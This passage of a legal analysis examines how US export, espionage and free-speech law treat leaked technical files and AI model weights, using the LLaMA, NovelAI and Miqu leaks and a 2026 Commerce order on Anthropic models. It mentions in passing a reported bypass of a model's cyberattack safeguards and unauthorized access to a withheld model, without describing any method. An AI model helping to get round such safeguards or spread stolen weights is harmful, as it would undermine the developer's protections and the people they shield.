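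In *United States v. Mak* (2012), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction and approved the jury instructions. The burden of proof could matter a great deal in a real leak case. If a defendant shows that a newspaper printed the same drawing, the burden is on the prosecutors to prove him wrong.

Mak's lawyers also argued that officials had not certified the documents as technical data until months after his arrest. The court answered that the certification only confirmed that the law already covered them. Passing on leaked material can therefore be illegal without any official notice, though the lack of notice may help a redistributor show that he did not know it was illegal.

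On free speech, the court held that the arms export rules regulate information because of what it can be used for, regardless of its message, so the government needed only an important interest and reasonably narrow rules. It cited the ITAR's exclusion of published material as one reason the rules were narrow enough. A rule that kept everything published without approval under control would lack that support. The holding is also less solid because Mak had not raised the First Amendment at trial, so the court reviewed the point only for obvious error. In 2015 the Supreme Court took a broader view of when a law targets content, so another court might test the rules more strictly.

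Mak was trying to send his own employer's information abroad in secret, and the jury found that it was not public, so his documents were not leaked files either.

### Reports for Volkswagen

Public availability was a better defense for Edmund Heine, a German-born American citizen who had managed Ford operations in Europe. In 1940 he sent Volkswagen reports on the American aircraft industry, using addresses in New York and Peru to avoid detection. He gathered the material from magazines, technical journals, letters to manufacturers, conversations with factory employees and exhibits at the World's Fair. A jury convicted him of conspiring to violate the Espionage Act and of conspiring to act for a foreign government without registering.

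In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Heine* (1945), Judge Learned Hand reversed Heine's espionage conviction. He reasoned that the armed services decide what information can circulate safely, and that they consent to its spread by not trying to suppress it. Heine could therefore send abroad anything that people could lawfully broadcast within the country, even though he had arranged the information conveniently and misled his correspondents about his motives. The court upheld his conviction for failing to register as a foreign agent, because the jury could reasonably conclude that his real customer was the German government.

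The Ninth Circuit reached nearly the opposite result in *Posey*, holding that data freely available in the United States could still be illegal to export. The decisions are compatible because Hand was interpreting the phrase "relating to the national defense" in the Espionage Act, while the Ninth Circuit was applying export laws. Hand was also much more willing to accept a compilation of public facts than Warren was in 1979.

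Hand's reasoning gives little help to people who receive leaked material, because he relied on the services' consent. The Air Force does not consent to the spread of a classified process sheet when a contractor's employee posts it. Consent may be easier to infer years later if officials have let the sheet circulate without objecting, but silence is poor evidence of permission because only the government can declassify the sheet.

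### Publishing what somebody else stole

The Supreme Court directly addressed the disclosure of unlawfully obtained information in 2001. In May 1993, an unknown person had intercepted and recorded a mobile phone call in which Gloria Bartnicki, the chief negotiator for a Pennsylvania teachers' union, discussed pay talks with the union's president. The recording reached Jack Yocum, the head of a local taxpayers' group, who gave it to Frederick Vopper, a radio host who broadcast it. Federal law made anyone who disclosed an illegal recording liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that it had been made illegally.

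In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that wiretap law could not constitutionally be applied to the defendants. The Court said that "a stranger's illegal conduct" does not remove First Amendment protection from speech about a matter of public concern. The press-freedom group RCFP summarised the protection as covering media that are blameless for the illegal act, even if they know about it. The government had argued that punishing publishers would deter interception, but the Court found this too weak a justification because the usual way to deter a crime is to punish the person who committed it.

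That principle helps the newspaper that printed the engine sheet. The editors took no part in the employee's posting, and knowing that he lacked permission would not by itself make them liable. But the decision has limits. Justices Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, whose votes were needed for the majority, stressed that the broadcasters had acted lawfully before the broadcast and that listeners had an unusual interest in hearing the call because it included talk of violence. The Court also left open whether the same law could apply to disclosures of trade secrets, in a passage quoted in Infoplease's *Using Illegal Communication*.

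The rule does not cover a publisher who helped the source. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defense documents. Because he pleaded guilty, no court decided whether the First Amendment would have protected him.

*Bartnicki* is unlikely to protect employees who leak. In 1988 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the Espionage Act conviction of Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst who had sent classified satellite photographs to a British defense magazine. The court rejected his argument that the Act was aimed at spies and did not cover leaks to the press. The government did not prosecute the magazine.

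### Process sheets and program files

A technical file is a harder case than a taped phone call. The recording was itself the news, and listeners could understand it. A newspaper reporting the theft of the engine sheet could tell readers who posted it, how the company failed to protect it and whether the government was misleading anyone, without printing any of its temperatures. Judge Warren similarly saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear weapons.

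That does not always hold. If the company had told regulators that it heats the part to a safe temperature and the sheet shows otherwise, the number itself would be newsworthy. A court would have to ask what the particular detail contributes to public debate, and would probably give editors more benefit of the doubt than a mirror site that offers the whole file without comment.

California's courts faced this problem in a dispute over DVD copy protection. Someone had worked out the trade secrets behind it and posted a program that defeated it. Andrew Bunner, who had no part in that work, republished the program on his website. In 2003 the California Supreme Court held that an injunction against him would not violate the First Amendment if the information was still a trade secret. It distinguished *Bartnicki* because the technical content was not a matter of public concern. The following year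 a lower court threw out the injunction because the program had spread so widely that there was no longer any evident secret to protect.

Bunner lost the constitutional argument but won because the program had spread. A defendant who republished a classified file could not win that way and would have to rely entirely on the First Amendment.

### Whether model weights are speech

For model weights, the first question is whether the First Amendment covers them at all. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) concluded that this is unclear, but that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections.

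The argument that model weights are speech builds on the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein needed the State Department's permission to share his encryption program and an academic paper about it. A federal trial court held that both were speech and that the licensing requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, according to an article in Lawfare. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before a final ruling. Another Lawfare article extends the argument to AI and argues that rules aimed at language models deserve the strictest constitutional test. Language models learn from human speech and produce more text, so restricting what a model may contain can easily restrict what people may read.

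Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes the opposing view. It argues that a law restricting the transfer of dangerous weights regulates them for what they do, and that they generally express nothing. Programmers write source code for other people to read, but nobody can read a model's billions of numbers. Courts have still upheld limits on source code that targeted its function, so limits on weights should be easier to defend.

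The fact that people cannot read model weights does not decide whether the weights are protected, because nobody can read the data in a music file either, and music is protected. A better distinction is that a music file reproduces a performance somebody chose to give, while a model can produce answers that none of its developers chose or foresaw. On that basis, a rule against distributing weights that give substantial help with weapons looks like a rule about a tool, while a rule against weights that produce unpopular political opinions looks like censorship, even though both apply to the same kind of file. Courts will probably have to look at the purpose of each restriction, so a ruling on one may not settle whether another is allowed.

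Vagle's recommendation holds whichever side wins this argument. If a court later decides that weights are speech, it could entirely strike down a licensing system that lacks procedural protections, while one that already has them might survive. The standard protections come from a 1965 Supreme Court case on film censorship, which requires the censor to decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal and carry the burden of proof there. Courts also expect clear standards for granting permission. The arms export system would fall short of these requirements, since Congress has barred judicial review of the decision to put an item on the Munitions List.

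These protections have drawbacks. Officials might have to reveal sensitive test results to justify a refusal, and they might not have time to test a new model properly before a short deadline. The protections also mainly help developers who want to publish and are willing to ask first, since thieves will not apply for a licence and people who copy stolen weights usually have no existing relationship with the licensing office.

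*Bartnicki* would probably protect a magazine that described how a stolen model behaves or printed some of its answers. It would protect a site that hosts the complete weights only if a court found that the weights are speech and that distributing them contributes to debate on a matter of public concern. The site could argue the second point, since outside researchers might use the weights to check a developer's safety claims. But hosting also gives the working system to people with no interest in that debate.

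An injunction against the host would not stop others from publishing the weights, the same problem that ended the *Progressive* case. Khawam (2026) observed in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they are published. A court order cannot recover copies from people it does not reach. An injunction might still be useful in the first hour, when one site has the only public copy.

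### The leaker, the redistributor and the downloader

People who handle a leaked file face different risks under each set of rules. In the table, a "knowing redistributor" knows that the release was unauthorized and that the law may still control the file, but took no part in the leak. An "unknowing downloader" has no idea that anything is wrong.

| Rules | Leaker | Knowing redistributor | Unknowing downloader |
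|---|---|---|---|
| ITAR | Exposed, and to criminal charges if the release was willful | Exposed while the data is only on the internet; probably not for passing on what a newspaper on public sale has printed | No criminal exposure; some civil risk if he sends the data abroad |
| EAR | Doubtful for posting to an open website; exposed for any earlier unlicensed transfer | Mostly safe, apart from the disputed reach of General Prohibition Ten | Safe |
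| Espionage Act, for national defense information | Exposed | Exposed on White's reading of the statute, with a serious First Amendment defense | Safe until he learns what he has |
| Atomic Energy Act, for Restricted Data | Exposed | Exposed if he has reason to believe that disclosure will injure the United States or help a foreign nation; a court may also forbid publication | Unlikely to be exposed |

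The leaker is in the worst position in every row, while the redistributor's position varies most. A mirror operator who knowingly copies a military process sheet to an open website could face prosecution under the ITAR, but copying a civilian sheet in the same circumstances is probably not an export offence. Both sheets might describe the same kind of part, so the operator would have little reason to notice the difference.

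Someone who downloads a leaked file can also become a redistributor without taking any further action. Suppose he saves what he takes for an ordinary engineering document in a folder he shares with a colleague in France. If he then reads in the newspaper that the document is a classified Air Force process sheet, he can no longer rely on ignorance. Continuing to share it could violate both the ITAR and the Espionage Act, and on White's reading of section 793(e), even keeping it could be a crime. Because the statute refers to delivering the document to an officer entitled to receive it, he should talk to a lawyer before doing anything else, including deleting the file.

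## The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model

On 3 March 2023, someone posted a link on the anonymous message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights of LLaMA, Meta's language model. Meta had meant the model only for approved researchers. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. No government appears to have treated the leak as an export matter. It is still a useful test of the export rules because it involved a whole working model and Meta tried to stop the copying.

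### The release to researchers

Meta had announced the model on 24 February. LLaMA came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, which for this purpose means weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), small models would help researchers without large computer systems to study problems such as bias and false statements. People at universities, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories anywhere in the world could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case.

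OpenAI and Google kept the weights of their newest models on their own servers and let customers use the models remotely. Meta gave approved researchers the LLaMA weights. The researchers could examine and modify the model freely, but each also had a complete copy that they could lose or pass on.

Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* restricted the model to non-commercial research and ruled out military and surveillance uses. It also required users to obey export control law, and specifically barred them from transferring the model to sanctioned countries or restricted parties and from disguising their own location. Researchers could "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" for their own non-commercial research, as long as they attached the licence and a copyright notice to any copies. They could not extend this permission to anyone else. A researcher could perhaps have shared the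 weights with a collaborator, but posting them publicly on 4chan went well beyond what the licence allowed.

LLaMA leaked one week after Meta began taking requests for access, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). It was shared through a torrent, where people who download a file also pass pieces of it to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone asked Meta to add the torrent link to the company's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

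Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but that the company still believed its approach balanced responsibility and openness. The statement does not specify whether the leaker was an approved researcher who broke the terms or an outsider who got the files dishonestly. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position because its model was still fairly closed to the general public but accessible to every malicious person who looked for it.

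### The takedown notices

Within days, Meta was asking websites to remove the model. The head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, publicly warned users not to upload the weights. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a project that helped people download LLaMA. Meta's agent stated that most or all of the copies other users had made of the project also infringed Meta's rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 projects.

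Removing these pages made the weights harder to find but did not affect the torrent. *AI Model Weights*, later published by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), explains that a hosting site can remove a model, but people who have already downloaded it can share it in other ways. Takedown requests may work better against large or heavily used models, because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres. The smallest version of LLaMA was a poor target for such requests, because its 7 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit easily on a laptop.

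### What developers built

A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on an ordinary computer. A few days later, a group at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model that it had trained to follow instructions. Stanford had received the weights under Meta's research licence, according to VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*, although Alpaca is often cited as something the leak made possible. The leak mattered more to developers without that access, who could now repeat and extend this kind of work.

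At the end of March, researchers from several universities released Vicuna, a chatbot model also derived from LLaMA. By 19 April, Willison (2023) was describing LLaVA, which combined Vicuna with an image-recognition model and could discuss pictures.

To comply with Meta's licence, the Vicuna team at first published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's. Users had to get the original weights themselves and add the differences to them. Anyone willing to ignore the licence could download the originals from the torrent, so the restriction mainly affected people who were trying to follow the rules, as in the case of the engine company's compliance officer.

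### The Senators' letter

On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and senior Republican of a subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In their letter, they put the word "leak" in quotation marks (U.S. Senate, 2023). They thought Meta should have known the model would spread, given how little protection it had, and they found no sign that the company had seriously assessed the risk beforehand.

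The senators accepted that open models can help researchers find flaws and can stop a few companies from dominating the field, but they worried more about spam, fraud, malware and harassment. They wrote that LLaMA would produce a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, while ChatGPT would refuse the request. They added that people had already used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder.

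The senators asked nine questions, including how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, whether it had considered remote access instead, and what it had done since the leak, including any takedown notices. They wanted answers by 15 June. They complained that the model was now available to anyone in the world, but they did not mention export control in any of their questions.

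According to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Meta does not appear to have published any answers. The senators had worried about how openly Meta released LLaMA, but on 18 July it released a stronger successor, Llama 2, even more openly. Anyone who accepted the licence could use it, including most businesses.

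After that, there was little practical reason to keep trying to track down copies of the first model. The public debate moved from whether Meta could keep control of its weights to whether it should give them away. A year later, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that there was not enough evidence either to determine that restrictions on open weights were warranted or to rule out future restrictions. It also warned that evidence of a danger might appear only after developers had released the models that posed it.

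### What export control covered in 2023

Before the leak, LLaMA's weights were an unpublished item of US origin, so they were subject to the EAR, but no entry on the control list covered them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) later adopted a control on weights, describing the control as new and its entry, ECCN 4E091, as "newly created". There was therefore no licence requirement specific to AI models for the leak to end.

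Some general requirements did apply, because items subject to the EAR without an entry of their own fall into a residual category, EAR99. Exporters can send these items to most places without a licence, but not to embargoed countries, to certain named companies or for certain weapons uses. Meta's licence terms on exports largely repeated these limits. If the leak took the weights outside the EAR, it ended most of these requirements, although General Prohibition Seven would still have barred an American from knowingly supplying the weights to the weapons programmes it covers.

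LLaMA was also far too small for the control that came later. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, ECCN 4E091 covered closed-weight models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or piece of a word in the training text. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta trained the largest LLaMA model on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives:

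6 × 65 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations

This is about 1/180 of the threshold. Training the smallest model, on one trillion tokens, took about 1/2,400 of the threshold. Even the largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and two trillion training tokens, needed about 8.4 × 10^23 operations.

The 2025 control would therefore not have covered LLaMA even if nobody had leaked it. The senators' concerns may still have been reasonable, because BIS chose its threshold with the most advanced models and risks such as chemical weapons and major cyberattacks in mind. A much smaller model can write a convincing letter impersonating someone's son.

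### Whether the leaked weights were "published"

The weights were probably not published in the EAR's sense while only approved researchers had them, because those researchers could distribute the model only for their own non-commercial research.

The torrent let anyone get the files without applying to Meta or accepting its terms. The eCFR's definition of "published" includes "unlimited distribution" in any form, so it does not matter that the files passed between users' computers instead of sitting on one website. The weights were unclassified, and the special conditions for encryption software did not apply to them. On the better reading of the EAR, they were published soon after the leak, although BIS never ruled on the question.

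Meta would have had a weak argument that its licence still applied to strangers who downloaded the files from 4chan. Under the agreement, a person accepts the terms by using the software, even without clicking a button. But courts generally look for evidence that a person had notice of terms before holding him to them, and these downloaders may never have seen the licence. The argument might have worked against someone who had read it. Many downloaders did know from the news that Meta had not approved the release, but that doesn't mean they agreed to the licence.

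The takedown notices help Meta even less. They relied on copyright, which BIS does not count as a restriction on dissemination, so they did not keep the weights under export control even if Meta holds a copyright in them. It is doubtful that it does, since American copyright law requires a human author and a training program sets the numbers automatically.

They might have had an indirect effect if they had come sooner. If Meta had removed the only accessible copy within minutes, it could have argued that the public never really had the model. But it sent the notice to GitHub 17 days after the torrent appeared, when people on several continents were already running LLaMA at home. (A claim under trade-secret law would raise separate issues.)

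Llama 2 raised no question of consent because Meta itself released the weights. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) did, however, require people who passed on the model to include a copy of the agreement and follow Meta's acceptable use policy. Companies whose services had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta. A very strict reader could treat these conditions as restrictions on dissemination and conclude that Llama 2 was never published. The Bureau of Industry and Security evidently takes a more relaxed view, since in 2025 it described not requiring export licences for open-weight models as consistent with its "general practice".

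Each officially released copy of Llama 2 came with more terms than a leaked copy of LLaMA did for a stranger who had never agreed to anything. If Llama 2's terms do not prevent publication, it is hard to see why terms that most downloaders never accepted should have prevented it for LLaMA.

### If the ITAR had covered the weights

The result would have been very different if LLaMA's weights had counted as technical data under the ITAR. Even before the leak, Meta would have needed a licence or an exemption for each foreign researcher it approved, including any working in an American laboratory. A general-purpose model trained on Wikipedia, books, computer code and similar material is unlikely to count as technical data, but a model trained on missile designs might.

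The leaker's upload would have been an unlicensed export, at least as the trial judge in *Stagg* read the rules. It would not have put the weights in the public domain, because a torrent is not one of the ITAR's eight channels and no agency had approved the release. American developers would have needed the State Department's permission to post improved versions, and the Department could have written to GitHub and Hugging Face to make sure they knew about this requirement.

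Export controls would also have applied to people who thought they were only downloading the weights. Torrent software normally sends pieces of a file to other users while downloading it, and some of those users are likely to be abroad. An American could have exported technical data without realising that he was sending anything. He would probably not have been convicted of a crime, because a conviction requires willfulness, but it is less clear whether he could have faced civil penalties.

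A newspaper can put a military process sheet into the public domain by printing it, but LLaMA's weights are too long for a newspaper to print. At 10,000 numbers to a page, the 65 billion parameters of the largest version would fill 6.5 million pages. A public library could lend out the weights on a disk, which would fit the library channel fairly well. The operator of a site such as Hugging Face, which catalogues models and lets the public download them, might also claim that the site is an online library of the kind the *Stagg* judge accepted, but a court would have to distinguish it from an ordinary file-sharing site.

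The later release of Llama 2 would not have helped people who held the leaked model, because the two models have different weights and publishing one does not put the other in the public domain. Meta would have needed approval for that release too if Llama 2 had contained technical data.

### NovelAI and Miqu

Other model weights leaked both before and after LLaMA's. In October 2022, an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small American company that sold access to an anime-style image generator. The company's software and model weights soon appeared in a torrent. NovelAI announced the breach and said it was investigating, but it could not recall the files. Hobbyists blended the stolen weights into other image models and shared those too.

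NovelAI had made its model by further training Stable Diffusion, an image model whose developers had already released the weights. The theft hurt the company because customers were paying for its improvements. It mattered less for export control, since much of the underlying technology was public and no control-list entry covered the rest.

The French company Mistral reacted differently to a leak in January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded a language model named "Miqu" to Hugging Face, and people who tested it noticed that it resembled one of Mistral's unreleased models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on the social network X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model in a compressed and watermarked form. Mistral had developed it from Llama 2. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the uploader might consider giving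 credit, but did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files.

Mensch's response came close to consent after the fact, but he did not grant anyone a licence. A business that built a product on Miqu would have taken a legal risk that a hobbyist could probably ignore. He also confirmed to users that the model was genuine, which an intelligence agency would have tried hard to avoid. Mistral had less to fear from confirming it, because people could already test how well the model worked.

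There is no public sign that a government used export controls in response to either leak. Meta's objections and Mistral's tolerance probably didn't affect the weights' export status, because anyone could already get the weights and pass them on by the time each company responded.

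## How US export rules would treat leaked model weights in 2025 and 2026

When LLaMA leaked in 2023, no entry on the Commerce Control List covered model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added one in January 2025 but never enforced it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two AI models by sending a letter to the company that made them, and in November 2026 BIS removed the entry. Whether someone needed a licence to send a stolen model abroad has therefore depended on the date, though the date probably matters much less once a thief has posted the weights for anyone to download.

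### The entry for model weights

The entry, ECCN 4E091, was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a package of controls on AI chips and models that the Biden administration issued a week before it left office. The entry covered closed models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. According to Perkins Coie, BIS chose this measure because it considered computation a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. The proxy is rough, since a developer with better methods can build a stronger model with fewer operations. *The Open Weight Paradox* puts the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta was giving away at the time, at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the threshold.

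Exporters would have needed a licence to send covered weights to any country, and BIS would have presumed that it should refuse every application, as LexBlog reported. But according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a large exception would have let companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries export the weights without applying, except to countries under a US arms embargo. For example, an American developer could still have moved its model to a data centre in Japan.

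The entry did not cover weights that were "published" under section 734.7(a) of the EAR. BIS cited its general practice and judged that the benefits of open-weight models "currently" outweighed their risks, which left room for a different answer if open models became more dangerous. *The Open Weight Paradox* adds another reason, which is that meaningful enforcement becomes impractical once weights are public.

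A second exclusion meant the threshold could rise. According to National Law Review, the entry did not cover any model that took fewer operations to train than the most advanced published model. If someone released an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer would also fall outside the entry. Presumably, the reason was that controlling a model achieves little when foreigners can download a better one, although a closed model can be better than an open one that took more computation to train.

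### Whether stolen weights counted as published

The exclusion for published weights used the general definition of "published" in section 734.7(a), with no separate test for theft. On the better reading, ECCN 4E091 would therefore have stopped covering a closed model's weights once a thief posted them as a torrent open to everyone. This is an inference from the text, because BIS never ruled on such a case.

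BIS could have argued against this reading that a closed model remains closed if its developer never agreed to open it. Its own reasons would have supported that argument. The benefits of open-weight models come largely from developers who decide to share their work, and a theft involves no such decision. BIS also planned security conditions for the exports it allowed, so it clearly wanted to keep the weights from the wrong people.

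But *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, by the law firm King & Spalding, defines a closed-weight model as one whose weights are not publicly available. BIS had received comments about unauthorized internet posting in 2015, and it wrote the entry two years after the LLaMA leak, so it could easily have limited the exclusion to weights published with the developer's consent.

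If a stolen model counts as published, the moving threshold means that one theft could end the special licence requirement for several models that nobody had stolen. Suppose a thief posts a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and a rival company has a closed model that took 2 × 10^26. The rival's model would then drop out of the entry too. BIS is unlikely to have wanted this, which gives some support to a narrower reading of "published", although amending the second exclusion would have been a more natural fix.

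### The end of the entry

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion rule. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, and that the Commerce Department said a formal notice would follow.

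The notice took 18 months, during which the entry remained in the regulations although the government had promised not to enforce it. Several commentators wrote as if it had already been removed. For most developers, the difference between non-enforcement and repeal had no practical effect, but a cautious lawyer would still have distinguished them, because an instruction to enforcement staff is easier to reverse than a repeal.

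The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement and other changes to the regulations in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that mostly concerns chips and took effect on 19 November. BIS stated there that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster confirms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS removed ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights. BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of a rule on foreign-made computing items, but neither is an entry for weights.

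The control list therefore no longer has an entry specifically for model weights. Unpublished weights of US origin are still subject to the EAR. Most would presumably fall into EAR99, the residual category that covered LLaMA, where only the general limits on destinations, users and uses apply.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

The Commerce Department could restrict a particular model even if it was not on the control list. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any destination. The company also needed a licence to release either model to a foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users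 by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier, with safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Officials believed that someone had found a way around them. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

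The legal instrument was an "is-informed letter", in which BIS tells a named company that it needs a licence for a specified export. BIS can send one without first publishing a regulation or asking for comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China, usually naming the customers it was worried about, and that the government does not publish them. Bloomberg published this one on 16 June.

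Lutnick relied on two legal authorities. The first, section 744.22 of the EAR, covers military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia. The second, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (the statute behind the EAR), permits "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never used the second power before, according to an expert cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance.

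Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd to cite a provision about a few countries' intelligence services in an order that covered every foreigner. The choice makes more sense if officials were worried about diversion, since a licence requirement for Germany can keep an item from being sent on to Russia. That explanation is much weaker for a German engineer at Anthropic's California office, unless officials had reason to think she would pass the model on.

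Four House members asked in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether open-weight models that anyone could download had the same capability as Anthropic's model. If they did, the department's letter would have kept a foreign hacker from using Anthropic's model but not from getting the capability elsewhere. S&P Global reported that Kessler later told Congress the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

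The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as saying the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate. On 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards, Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day.

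*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that Commerce reversed the restriction because it was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. According to Lawfare, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the letter and advertised that any business could run it on its own hardware. This explanation may be right, but the timing fits the official explanation equally well, since Commerce eased the controls as Anthropic added protections.

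### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Anthropic's customers never had the weights. They sent questions to servers that ran the model and returned its answers. The letter therefore raised the question of whether a company exports a model when it lets a foreigner use it.

The government's best argument starts from the breadth of export law. As export attorney Dilyn Loveless set it out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and an advanced AI model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Officials could add that using a model can reveal a good deal about it. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic had itself complained that Chinese laboratories were doing this to its models.

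*Harvard Law Review* replied that, under the text of the regulations, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and theoretical access is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answer a release.

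BIS's past opinions support the same conclusion. In 2009 it concluded that providing computing power over the internet is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS also took the position that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use. Its supporters would have had little reason to seek this if existing law already covered remote use.

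A narrower theory is more promising for the government. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model gives a foreigner instructions for building controlled equipment for cyberattacks, those instructions could be controlled technology. But the letter restricted the models as a whole. Under the narrower theory, officials would have had to identify the controlled items, and they could not have justified blocking harmless uses, such as getting help with a poem.

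The critics have the better argument on the text. A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised it, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before any court had ruled on it. BIS took a more cautious route that November. Its new rule requires a licence to export chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies and certain others. Because the licence is for exporting the chips, BIS did not have to declare that remote use is an export.

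None of this helps someone who sends the weights themselves abroad, for example by torrent, because the recipient gets the same files Anthropic kept on its servers. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export control because they are "the actual technology item itself", and *Harvard Law Review* agrees that access to them is probably a release.

### The unauthorized access of April 2026

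The difference between using a model and having it also matters for deciding when a model becomes public. In April 2026, before the dispute with Commerce, a few people gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had held back from wide release because of its hacking abilities. The restriction failed to keep those people out, but the rest of the public still had no way to get the model.

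The intruders' access to Mythos did not make the model "published" under the EAR. Copying the weights would not have changed that, as long as the intruders kept the copy to themselves. If one of them had then emailed the weights to a friend in an embargoed country, he could not have used the earlier leak as a defense.

A model is not published just because many people use it. *Harvard Law Review* suggested that Anthropic might escape the June letter under section 734.7, the exclusion for widely disseminated software. This seems doubtful for Fable 5, because Anthropic sold access to it as a service, and customers could not copy the software, run it themselves or pass it on.

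A developer that discovers an intrusion has reason to act quickly. While the thieves keep the weights secret, export controls still apply, and police may be able to recover every copy. If the thieves post the weights on a public website, the controls no longer apply and full recovery is no longer possible.

### One theft on three dates

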